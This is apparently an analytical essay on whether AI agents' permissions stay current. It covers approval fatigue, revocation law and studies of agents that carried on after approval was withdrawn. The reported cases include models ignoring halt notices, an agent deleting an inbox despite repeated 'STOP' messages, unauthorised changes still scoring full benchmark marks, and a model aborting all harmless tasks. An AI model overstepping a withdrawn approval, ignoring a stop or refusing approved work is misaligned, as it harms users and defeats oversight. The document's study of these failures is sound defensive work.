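The value of asking therefore depends heavily on s. Anthropic reported the 93 percent acceptance rate for Claude Code's prompts when describing "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the rate was 97 percent.

Neither number measures how carefully users read the requests. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user accepts those 97 and refuses the other three, but someone who reads nothing and refuses three at random also accepts 97. A researcher has to know which requests were harmful to tell these users apart.

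Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they say no readily enough when asked about what they want done. But this gap doesn't measure inattention either, because people may find more to object to in a plan and may reject one only to ask for changes.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more informative, because the command they saw was known to be dangerous. Testers refused 13.6 percent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

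People seem to do better with everyday actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four matters, such as spending money and deleting things. By Yan's counts, the group that approved each action stopped about 60 percent of the overreaching actions, and the group with standing rules stopped about 40 percent.

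The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but fewer prompts did not by themselves produce better answers. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group did so because somebody approved them at the prompt. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why these people approved more. Perhaps, having just written rules, they took each prompt as a sign that the rules were working. The time people spent was not reliably lower once it included writing the rules.

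The table applies these rates to a $2 question to Dana on Thursday, with p at 5.8 percent.

| Who answers | Share of bad actions caught | Smallest loss that justifies asking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who catches everything | 100% | $34 |
| People approving each everyday action | about 60% | $57 |
| Testers reviewing commands, early in a session | about 17% | $202 |
| The same testers, all sessions | 13.6% | $253 |
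| The same testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | $687 |

If Dana caught unwanted renewals only as often as the testers caught dangerous code overall, asking her would not be worth the interruption, even for the $200 renewal. She would probably do better, because recognising a tool she no longer wants is easier than spotting the danger in a line of code. But she would presumably catch a smaller share if the agent asked her about everything.

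If Dana answers carelessly and catches only half of the lapses, each lapse lasts longer, and the best interval between questions about her $40 payments falls from about three days to under two. But that calculation assumes that every question gives her a fresh chance to notice a lapse, which becomes less likely the more questions she gets. An agent that responds to careless answers by asking more often may make them worse.

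### How people get rid of the questions

People who face too many prompts find ways to stop them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times.

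Anthropic interprets this as a different way of supervising, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, rather than approving each action beforehand as new users do. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so at least some of the earlier interventions were probably unnecessary. Stepping in works for a programmer who is watching the screen, but Dana can't interrupt a payment she doesn't know is happening.

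According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have either run it with permission checks bypassed or told it not to ask again about a shell command. Frequent prompts can thus lead users to grant permission with no time limit, which defeats the purpose of reconfirmation.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt had given the user too little information. Someone who approves a command to run a setup script, for example, approves whatever the script contains. Because the paper looked only at cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

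Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue. On this view, if Dana says yes ten times in a row, the agent can't conclude that she wants it to stop asking. Nor is it safe to assume that developers who review an agent's code closely also look closely at the actions it asks to take. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether they do.

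### How well an old answer predicts a new one

The agent could skip many questions if Dana's earlier answers reliably predicted her later ones. Researchers studied this on phones years before AI agents were common.

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues had 36 people use modified Android phones for a week, then asked them about 423 occasions when an app had used protected data, such as their location, while they were using the phone. Participants said they would have blocked 35 percent of these uses: 29 percent when the app was visible and 43 percent when it was working in the background. Asking every time would have been impractical, because apps requested the most sensitive kinds of access about 213 times an hour.

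The alternative is to ask once and reuse the answer, as phones had begun to do. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 131 people over an average of 32 days. Once a day, each participant's phone asked whether they would have allowed an app's recent use of data, which produced 4,224 answers in total. For the median participant, the first answer about a given app and type of data matched later answers 84.6 percent of the time. Reusing the first answer would have allowed something the person wanted to block in a median of 6.6 percent of cases, and blocked something they wanted to allow in a median of 5.0 percent.

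These figures combine two groups of people who differed widely. Just over half of the participants allowed or denied nearly everything, and their first answers were right about 93 percent of the time. The other 47 percent decided according to the situation, and their first answers were right only 64.5 percent of the time. If Dana has always given the same answer about a kind of payment, an agent has some reason to reuse it, but if her answers have varied, the agent should ask again. However, the participants knew that their answers would not change what the phone did, so they may have answered differently from people whose apps would stop working.

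People's choices about sharing data are also less consistent in some areas than in others. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people what data an imagined assistant could share with various tools. About 85 percent would let it share either everything or nothing with entertainment and smart-home tools, but only 32 to 44 percent were that consistent for shopping, finance and travel.

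The researchers also built a model that predicted people's decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. When the model had none of a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 percent, and adding just a few raised it considerably. A few answers from Dana could therefore save her many questions, though the agent should probably rely on prediction less for payments than for most other decisions.

When participants wrongly thought a tool needed some piece of information, they agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time, even though every question included a warning that the assistant might collect too much. An agent that learned from those answers would repeat their mistake.

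### Estimating the rate without measuring it directly

None of these studies measures λ for AI agents. The 2017 phone study compares answers over several weeks, but it doesn't separate a change of mind from a change of situation. Wu and colleagues collected each person's answers in a single session of about 18 minutes, which is too short for many people to change their minds.

The nearest figure to λ comes from Anthropic's classification of why people interrupt Claude Code. In 5 percent of interruptions, users wanted to change the requirements partway through the task. But these users were present and spoke up, whereas λ covers changes the agent never hears about. The figure is also a share of interruptions, not a daily rate.

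The rule depends on p · s, the chance that there was a lapse and that the question caught it. A developer could estimate this without knowing λ by having an agent ask for reconfirmation at random times, because the share of users who say no after t days is roughly p · s. If 3 percent cancel an arrangement when the agent asks after a week, then asking at that point is worth a $2 interruption whenever a wrong payment would cost the user more than about $67.

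Some users would cancel by mistake and inflate the estimate, so the developer would also have to count how many later restored the arrangement. A low refusal rate could still mean either that people were content or that they weren't reading. The developer could tell which by including a few harmless test requests that no attentive user should approve, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

### Making questions cheaper and mistakes smaller

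Much of the time Dana loses to a question comes from the interruption, so the agent can save her time by putting several questions in one message. Suppose the attention she gives a list of five renewals is worth $3, compared with $10 for five separate messages. She catches at least as many lapses per dollar with the list if she catches at least 30 percent as many as she would have by answering separately. She could catch fewer than that if she sees four familiar renewals and approves the fifth without looking. The agent should therefore put the renewal whose price has doubled at the top and let her refuse it alone.

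Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance for designers from Amazon Web Services, takes a similar approach. When an agent needs permission for several tools, the user sees one request at a time and can skip any of them. Batching would also help the agent that files receipts overnight, which could file those it is sure of and ask about the rest in a single message in the morning.

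Asking early lets Dana answer when it suits her, perhaps before she travels, but it gives her answer more time to become outdated. At the invented rate of 0.02 a day, the chance of a lapse is 2 percent within a day of her answer and 13 percent within a week. For a payment due next week, the agent could ask now and tell her how to change her answer before the supplier charges her card.

The agent can also reduce the loss from a mistake. If the supplier gives refunds for 30 days, Dana may need only ten minutes, or $10 of her time, to fill out a form and reverse an unwanted $200 renewal. The expected loss on Thursday is then 58 cents, so the agent should pay and tell her that she can get a refund. In a longer job, it can complete the reversible steps and ask just before an irreversible one. Irreversible steps may be rare. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8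 percent appeared to be irreversible, though the share could be higher among agents that pay bills and send letters.

How the agent phrases the question affects whether the user notices a problem. Dana can answer "Continue with renewals?" without thinking about any particular subscription. A better message would give the tool's name, the old and new prices, the charge date and the refund terms. Salerno and colleagues and Cloudscape Design System both call for requests to make clear whether the user can undo the action. For irreversible deletions, Cloudscape also has the user type a phrase, which takes more effort than a tap and so suits only a few decisions.

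A refusal can be hard to interpret. If Dana says no, she may be rejecting the new price, the design tool or the whole arrangement. Salerno and colleagues recommend that users be able to reject one action without ruling out an entire approach, and the reverse. Cloudscape Design System lets a user allow a tool once, for the current conversation or always, but gives no similar choice for a refusal. It also has no option between one conversation and always, although a month might suit Dana best. It presents the longer options as a way to reduce repeated prompts, but if Dana picks "Always allow" because she is tired of answering, she gives the agent permanent permission when her answer is least reliable.

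Dana may also not answer. Cloudscape Design System tells designers to cancel an expired request and report that nothing happened. That is sensible for a new action, but Dana has already approved her renewals in general terms, and doing nothing could leave her without software she needs. The agent has to compare the likely losses. If there is a 5.8 percent chance that her approval has lapsed, paying $185 for her accounting software has an expected loss of about $11, so the agent should pay if going without the software would cost her noticeably more than that. If there is an even chance that she would refuse the design tool, paying is better only if losing the tool would cost her more than $195. Unless the agent has reason to think the loss would be that large, it should leave the bill unpaid and tell her.

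## Whether the agent learns that a permission has been withdrawn

Suppose that on Wednesday Dana decides to stop the renewals, and this time she writes to tell the agent. She is at an airport, and her phone doesn't send the message until she lands on Friday. On Thursday the agent, having heard nothing, pays $185 for her accounting software. It applied the presumption of continuance correctly and still spent money she had decided to keep. The presumption is safe only if the agent learns of a withdrawal in time, and when it doesn't, somebody has to bear the loss.

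### Who pays before the news arrives

In American law the principal bears most of that loss. Under § 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A human assistant who paid the bill on Thursday would therefore have had authority to pay it, and Dana would lose the $185. Dana also has to direct the revocation to the assistant. If she tells only her accountant, and the accountant tells nobody, the assistant's authority continues.

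Section 3.07 sets the same condition for a principal's death, which ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. Under this rule, a payment the agent makes in ignorance of the death is still authorised. A get, by contrast, is void if it arrives after the husband's death, even if the messenger didn't know he had died. The section has no notice condition for a principal that is a company, so if Dana's agent works for her company, the agent's authority could end without anyone telling it.

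Placing the risk on the principal makes sense when she has changed her mind, because nobody else knows and sending a message takes her little effort. It makes less sense when she has died, although her executor can still write to the agent.

Dana may still be bound by what the agent does after it learns that she has withdrawn its permission. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for her. Under § 3.11, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and it ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably hold that belief. Suppose Dana once introduced her assistant to a supplier as the person who handles her subscriptions. If the assistant reads her message on Friday and signs a renewal on Saturday, the assistant has breached a duty to her, but the supplier can probably hold her to the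 contract unless she has also told the supplier about the withdrawal.

*Authority of Agents* (Bonell, 2003), a draft for an international set of contract principles, uses two examples to show when a public notice is enough to tell outsiders that an agent's authority has ended. In the first, a company advertises its new branch manager in a local newspaper and later withdraws the manager's authority. A notice in the same newspaper is enough to inform the branch's customers. In the second, a sales representative keeps taking orders from a retailer, a regular customer, after the principal has gone bankrupt. Official publication of the bankruptcy is not enough by itself, presumably because a retailer placing a routine order doesn't read such announcements.

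The examples suggest withdrawing a permission through the same channel used to give it. Dana gave hers in conversation, and an agent that never reads the settings page may not learn that she has switched the permission off there. But a message in the conversation doesn't cancel the agent's access token.

### Where a husband may cancel a divorce

The Mishnah has a stricter rule about where a withdrawal must happen. A husband who has sent his wife a get (a bill of divorce) can cancel it by meeting the messenger on the road or by sending a second messenger after the first. He can also cancel it by telling his wife, in person or through someone else, before the get reaches her. Once she has it, he can no longer cancel it. The medieval commentator Bartenura adds, in *Mishnayos Gittin Perek 4 Mishnah 1*, that this is so even if people saw him trying to cancel it from the start.

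According to the *Babylonian Talmud*, a husband who has sent his wife a divorce by messenger can cancel it even if he meets the messenger by chance. The rabbis took him at his word rather than suspecting that, because he had made no effort to catch the messenger, he only wanted to annoy his wife by delaying the divorce for a month or two. An AI agent would do well to treat a casual "actually, leave the renewals" the same way and stop without first asking whether Dana really means it.

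In earlier times a husband could also assemble a court wherever he was and cancel the get there. The cancellation was valid even if neither the messenger nor the wife knew of it. Rabban Gamaliel the Elder, a leading rabbi of the first century, banned the practice. A footnote in this translation explains that the messenger might deliver the get without knowing it had been cancelled, and the woman might remarry relying on it.

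Hadran's *Gittin 33* describes a later disagreement about which harm the ban was meant to prevent. Rabbi Yohanan thought it protected children. He held that a husband could cancel a get in front of just two people, too few for the news to become public. His wife would remarry without knowing she was still married to him, and the law would treat her later children as the offspring of adultery. Resh Lakish held that cancelling took three people, enough for word to spread. He thought the ban protected women who had received a valid get but were afraid to remarry in case their husbands had cancelled it somewhere.

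Resh Lakish's worry matters for AI agents because, if Dana can withdraw a permission in a place her agent never looks, the agent has a reason to doubt every permission it holds, including the many she hasn't withdrawn. It must then either keep asking her or accept a risk it can't estimate. If withdrawals have to be made where the agent or the supplier will see them, silence is again some evidence that a permission is still in force.

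The rabbis also disputed what happens when a husband ignores the ban. Rabbi Judah the Patriarch held that the cancellation still worked, but Rabban Shimon ben Gamaliel held that it did not, since otherwise the court's ordinance would have no force. Software designers face a similar choice when a user cancels in the wrong place. They can honour the cancellation and risk that some part of the system doesn't receive it, or they can reject it, in which case they should tell the user at once.

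The two rabbis disagreed again about a husband who had asked ten people to write a get. Rabbi Judah allowed him to cancel the request in front of some of them, but Rabban Shimon required all ten to be present. One explanation is that Rabban Shimon thought cancelling for some cancelled for all, so the others might go ahead without knowing they had lost their authority. The same problem can arise when an agent has handed parts of Dana's errand to other agents, if her message stops the main agent but the others carry on paying.

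In one story in the passage, Rabbi Yoshiya of Usha forced an unwilling husband to authorise a get, then told the husband's agents, five elders, to hide while they wrote it so that the husband couldn't find them and cancel. Whether or not hiding was justified in that case, the story shows a weakness in any rule that makes revocation depend on notice, because an agent can keep its authority longer by staying out of reach. A developer can guard against this by having the harness deliver new messages from the user before every payment, whether or not the model checks for them.

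### Agents that saw the notice and carried on

Notice is useful only if the agent acts on it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave older models the routine job of reporting a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. In the halt trials, the agent received a notice to halt after its first or second command. The notice was at the end of a command's output in half of these trials and in a message in the conversation in the other half.

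The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of the 40 trials. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, most of those remaining. They mentioned the notice in all 20 trials where it was in the conversation, but in none of the 20 where it was in the output. When they did mention it, they tended to finish the job first and then report that someone had asked them to halt. In a later run with the notice in the output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

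Ignoring the notice in the output is partly defensible, since an attacker could have planted it, but that reason doesn't apply to the notice in the conversation. These models are well behind current ones, so the experiment is better evidence that an agent can read a notice without obeying it than of how agents behave today.

Munirathinam also tested a program in the harness that looked for the notice and ended the session. It stopped all 120 trials across six models, whereas the models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120. The program succeeds almost by definition, since it leaves the model no further turn. That is a good reason to prefer it for a user who wants to be sure that an instruction to stop takes effect.

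### How newer models responded when an approval changed

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested whether more recent models notice that they have lost permission. In each of 18 tasks, an agent read some information, prepared a change and then made it on a local service. Its instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it was based on still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on.

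The test had three versions. In the first, the agent received no signal. In the second, it received a factual notice along with the result of its preparation. In the third, it received no notice but could use a tool to look up the current status. Each task ran with two different changes in each version, for a total of 36 runs per model. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task by making a change it no longer had authority to make.

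| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs where it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

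Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's filter against misuse in cybersecurity refused the other runs.

The first column overstates how often the models missed a change they could have discovered. In 22 of the 36 silent runs, nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task would have acted without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the information. Those 14 runs are a fairer measure of how much the models missed. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in eight of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in nine.

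A notice nearly eliminated unauthorised completions for the three strongest models. To confirm that the notice was responsible, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs in which the model had behaved identically up to the change. Unauthorised completions fell from 29 to none among 34 such pairs for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 17 to none among 20 pairs for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen, a small older model, had sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

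These notices came with a tool's result, much like the ones the older OpenAI models had ignored. The newer models may be better at reading such text, but they had also been told that the approval had to be current, which explained why the notice mattered. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

The results with the status tool depended mostly on how often each model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in all but two runs, and acted without authority in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't check in 24 runs, and made an unauthorised change in 24, including two where it didn't finish the task. Santos-Grueiro doesn't match these counts run by run, but they are consistent with both models obeying the status they found and only GPT-5.6 Sol checking it regularly. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed, so checking didn't stop it from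 working.

GPT-5.6 Sol does not always check whether a permission is still in force. In another part of the study, agents fixed a software bug and published the result, with release instructions that named a status command. After the agent had read the owner's approval for the live version, the owner withdrew it without telling the agent. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor the two Claude models ran the command before first trying to publish. Where the publishing service didn't check for approval, all 12 of their attempts went through, and the code passed its tests every time.

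Ordinary measures of success would not detect any of this. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from an established benchmark, such as changing an address, and withdrew it just before the agent made its first change. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and they received full marks because the benchmark's own scoring was based only on whether the final database was correct. A developer who trained or selected agents on such scores would see no reason to prefer an agent that checks whether its approval is still in force.

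The counts come from synthetic tasks that a single author designed, each run once per condition. They are good evidence that a notice changes what these models do, and that models differ widely in how often they check. But Dana can't use them to predict how often her own agent would pay a bill after she had told it not to.

### Refusing when nothing is wrong

A cautious agent can make the opposite mistake and abort a task that is still approved. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro gave the models 54 harmless tasks and versions of the same tasks in which some condition of the approval had failed and a flag marked the failure. The models could only commit or abort, and could not look anything up.

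GPT-5.6 Sol committed four of the 215 flagged actions and aborted all 54 harmless ones. Its stated reason was that someone should first reconfirm the approval. Claude Sonnet 5.5 committed none of the flagged actions and aborted 32 of the harmless ones. Qwen committed every harmless action and 207 of the flagged ones. The option to proceed was named "safe_commit", which may have made the models more hesitant by suggesting that they had to vouch for safety.

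GPT-5.6 Sol refused when it couldn't check, which is consistent with its behaviour in the service tasks, where it checked almost every time and then went ahead. For Dana, the effect of an agent's caution therefore depends on whether the agent can look up her current permissions. If it can, it pays her bill a second later than it otherwise would. If the record is offline on the day the payment for her accounting software is due, the agent may not pay, and she could lose the software.

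### A withdrawal between the check and the payment

Even an agent that always checks a permission before acting can miss its withdrawal. Dana may withdraw her permission after the agent looks it up but before it sends the payment. Lilienthal and Hong found that this kind of gap between two tool calls averaged 1.7 seconds, mostly because the model has to read the first result before making the second call. When they merged the two calls into one tool, the gap fell to 0.07 seconds.

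*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the gap in ten agents that use web pages and found the weakness widespread. The page keeps changing while the agent decides what to click. In one example, which could be Dana's design tool, the agent decides to buy at an acceptable price, then the page updates the price but leaves the "confirm" button where it was. The paper's remedy records changes to the page while the agent is planning and checks the record just before the click. If something relevant has changed, it cancels the click and tells the user. This cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to about a tenth of a second.

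A gap of 1.7 seconds hardly matters for Dana's own changes of mind. If there is a 2 percent chance that she withdraws her permission on any given day, the chance that she does so during that gap is about one in 2.5 million. If the supplier takes the money six hours after the agent orders, the chance rises to about one in 200. The risk is also greater when the timing isn't random. A dishonest website can change its price just after the agent has read it, and Dana may hit "stop" because she has seen a message that a payment is about to go out.

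Sometimes the software gives the model no chance to check a permission again. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets a developer require a person's approval before an action runs. Once the person approves, the toolkit runs the action without rereading the approval or the facts behind it. Santos-Grueiro altered the approval or the facts at that point in 23 runs, and all 28 pending changes still went through. More care by the model would not have helped, because it had no turn between the owner's change and the action.

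### Checking at the moment of effect

The service that carries out the action can prevent this by checking the permission as part of the same operation. A payment service would lock Dana's record, confirm that her permission is in force and covers this exact payment, take the money, and then release the record. A withdrawal that arrives before the lock blocks the payment. Once the record is locked, a withdrawal has to wait until the payment is complete, so it applies only to later payments.

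Santos-Grueiro compared this with a check on the agent's side, in a test where one service held the approval and another held the record to be changed. The agent-side check caught every approval that the owner withdrew before the check ran, and missed every one withdrawn just after. The protected version caught both. It was expected to let nothing unauthorised through, because the protection and the scoring applied the same rule. The more useful result is that it also let through the changes that still had a valid approval.

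When separate services hold the approval and the record, they can't lock both together so easily. In this design, the approval service issues a reservation that is good for one exact action and expires quickly, and the other service uses it up when it makes the change. Like any lease, a reservation already issued stays valid after a withdrawal, but its term can be very short. In tests with the two services on separate cloud machines, at least 99.69 percent of reservations went through within 0.3 seconds, as long as the agents weren't competing to change the same record. Dana's permission could therefore remain usable for a fraction of a second after she withdraws it, compared with up to an hour for an ordinary one-hour access token.

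The service also has to check that a single approval meets all the conditions for a payment. Suppose Dana approved the design tool at $90, later approved it at $195, and then withdrew only the second approval. A careless service might correctly find that she has an approval in force, the one for $90, and that $195 is the current price. It might then allow a payment of $195, although she has no approval in force for that amount. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in cases constructed to produce it, but a service that checks each condition separately could make it.

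A check can also be too strict. In one LangChain test, a person approved two changes to the same record, and the approval applied only to the record as it was at that time. The first change altered the record, so the service refused the second, although nobody had withdrawn the approval. If Dana's approvals depended on the exact state of her billing account, each renewal would change the account and so cancel the permission for the next one.

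An agent can at least learn from a refusal that its permission may no longer be in force. In the publishing tasks, the protected service rejected the live version in all 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models. In 11 of those runs, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a test site for which it had separate approval. In the other, it stopped. Agents had more trouble when they had to repair the permission themselves. In the service tasks where they could do this, for instance by completing a missing step, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 30 of 42 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 of 42.

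The payment service can enforce only what somebody has recorded. If Dana decides on the plane that she is finished with the design tool and tells nobody, the payment passes every check. If her message doesn't leave her phone until Friday, neither the service nor the agent has it on Thursday. She would be better off with a "stop" button that works directly at the payment service, just as the husband could go straight to his wife without catching the messenger. Then the withdrawal would count even if the agent was busy, broken or ignoring her.

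### What has gone wrong in real products

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 published security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each case, the product did something that the user's approval or the operator's policy didn't cover. In 12 cases, nothing had changed after the approval, and the product went beyond the scope of the approval, for example by running a command with arguments that the approval message hadn't displayed.

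In the other five, something changed after the approval and the product continued anyway. Because of one OpenClaw flaw, someone could rewrite a script after a user had approved running it, and the agent would run the new contents under the old approval. The developers fixed the flaw by having OpenClaw compare the script with a copy taken when the user approved it.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the split between 12 and five may reflect how that product works or how closely people have examined it. Only one of the five involved somebody tightening the rules after an approval. In the other four, a file, a setting or a location had changed. The advisories support checking the facts again when an action takes effect, but they are weak evidence of how often agents act after a principal has changed her mind.

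### When the news arrives in the middle of a job

An agent that learns of a withdrawal halfway through a job may do harm by stopping immediately. Bonell's draft lets an agent whose authority has ended do what is necessary to protect the principal's interests. In the draft's example, an agent who has bought perishable goods and then hears that the principal has died may still resell or store them. Munirathinam proposes a similar rule for AI agents, under which an agent may take the smallest step needed to leave things safe but may not treat an unfinished task as a reason to continue.

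The second half of that rule is harder to follow, because an agent can describe almost any remaining step as preventing harm. Suppose Dana's "stop the renewals" arrives after the agent has cancelled her old accounting plan but before it has bought the new one. Buying the new plan would prevent a gap in her records, but she has just told the agent not to buy it. Reinstating the old plan is the better choice if the supplier allows it at no charge. Otherwise, the agent should spend nothing and tell her straight away that she has no plan.

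Dana needs notice too. Under § 3.10, an agent's decision to give up its authority takes effect only when the principal has notice of it. If her agent decides from an ambiguous message that she has withdrawn the permission, and stops paying without telling her, she is relying, as the agent was on Thursday, on an arrangement that the other side has already ended.

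## Whether the agent still remembers what it was told

Dana told her agent not to email suppliers without showing her the draft first. Three weeks later, the agent may email one anyway because her instruction is no longer in the text that the model reads. Dana hasn't changed her mind, so she has no reason to remind the agent.

### How an instruction drops out

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When a session outgrows the window, the harness can leave part of it out (truncation) or summarize it (compaction). As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever compaction discards is unavailable to the model for the rest of the session.

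OpenAI truncates very long ChatGPT conversations, giving priority to the newest and most relevant text. Its Model Spec acknowledges that users may not know this, or which parts of the conversation the model can still see. Favoring new text makes standing instructions more likely to be cut, because people tend to give them at the start.

A model can also stop following an instruction that is still in its context window. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models debug a simulated web application in conversations of up to about 25 turns. A policy file gave them three requirements, such as quoting an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16, but always quoted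 the incident number. Of the other three models with results for each rule, two showed the same pattern and one, Gemma 4 31B, kept nearly every rule throughout.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention, since models give less weight to text that is further back. That can't be the whole explanation, because the requirements came from the same file and the models kept following them. Perhaps models keep following a requirement because their own replies contain examples of it. Every reply that quotes the incident number gives the model an example to follow, whereas a reply without bullet points contains no trace of the rule against them. These were only formatting rules, and a model might take more care over a ban on spending money.

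### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" according to Fortune (2026), asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Over about two minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", and the agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

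According to Yue, whose explanation Willison (2026) reproduces, the arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. An experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*, makes this explanation credible. They gave a similar task to an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when a message such as "continue" prompted it to go on, it deleted email without approval in 30 of those sessions. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam email.

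The summary dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those. It deleted email in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions, perhaps because the summary continued to describe deletion as the agent's job.

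Yue's agent may have started deleting because compaction removed an earlier instruction, but that doesn't explain why it ignored three new messages telling it to stop. A stop command enforced by the harness would have ended the deletions.

### What summaries keep and what they drop

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, a stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. When the rule was in their context, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of runs. For a ban on purchases above $100, which resembles Dana's limit, violations rose by 43 percentage points. Violations rose much less for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Compaction therefore mainly threatens compliance with rules specific to one user or company.

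In Chen's tests, whether an agent broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, however, and violations fell from 28 percent to 7 percent when the word limit rose from 15 to 300.

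Estimates of how often summaries lose an instruction vary widely. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17 percent of users' restrictions and preferences on average. But the researchers had put these before about 100,000 tokens of other material, sometimes more than a hundred separate chats joined together, and they mostly used small or open models to summarise. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real programming sessions from Claude Code and found that the next summary kept 81 percent of what users had asked for.

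That figure is more encouraging, but summaries were about six times as likely to drop a restriction as a goal. They dropped 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

Salle and colleagues also had models rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the harness included an instruction to preserve the user's constraints. About 36 percent of the rules lasted to the tenth summary, compared with about 3 percent if every summary had been as likely as the first to drop each surviving rule. This is probably because the average combines very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex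 left out 2.73. Both models are now several versions old, and newer ones may write better summaries.

The researchers attribute the pattern to what an agent can infer from its own work. An agent can see from a half-finished program what it is building, but not that the user ruled out using the internet. Similarly, Dana's agent could infer from its payment records that it handles her renewals, but not that she wants to see its emails.

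Losing the rules may not affect the quality of an agent's work. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier and more often made no clear difference to task scores, so a developer who watched only the scores would see nothing wrong. But Salle and colleagues couldn't show that losing the rules led models to cheat, because in their runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

### Why it is worse to forget a restriction

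An agent that forgets a permission can ask Dana for it again. If it forgets a restriction, though, it will do what she ruled out without asking. Telling it to ask when in doubt doesn't protect her, because it no longer has any sign that there is something to ask about.

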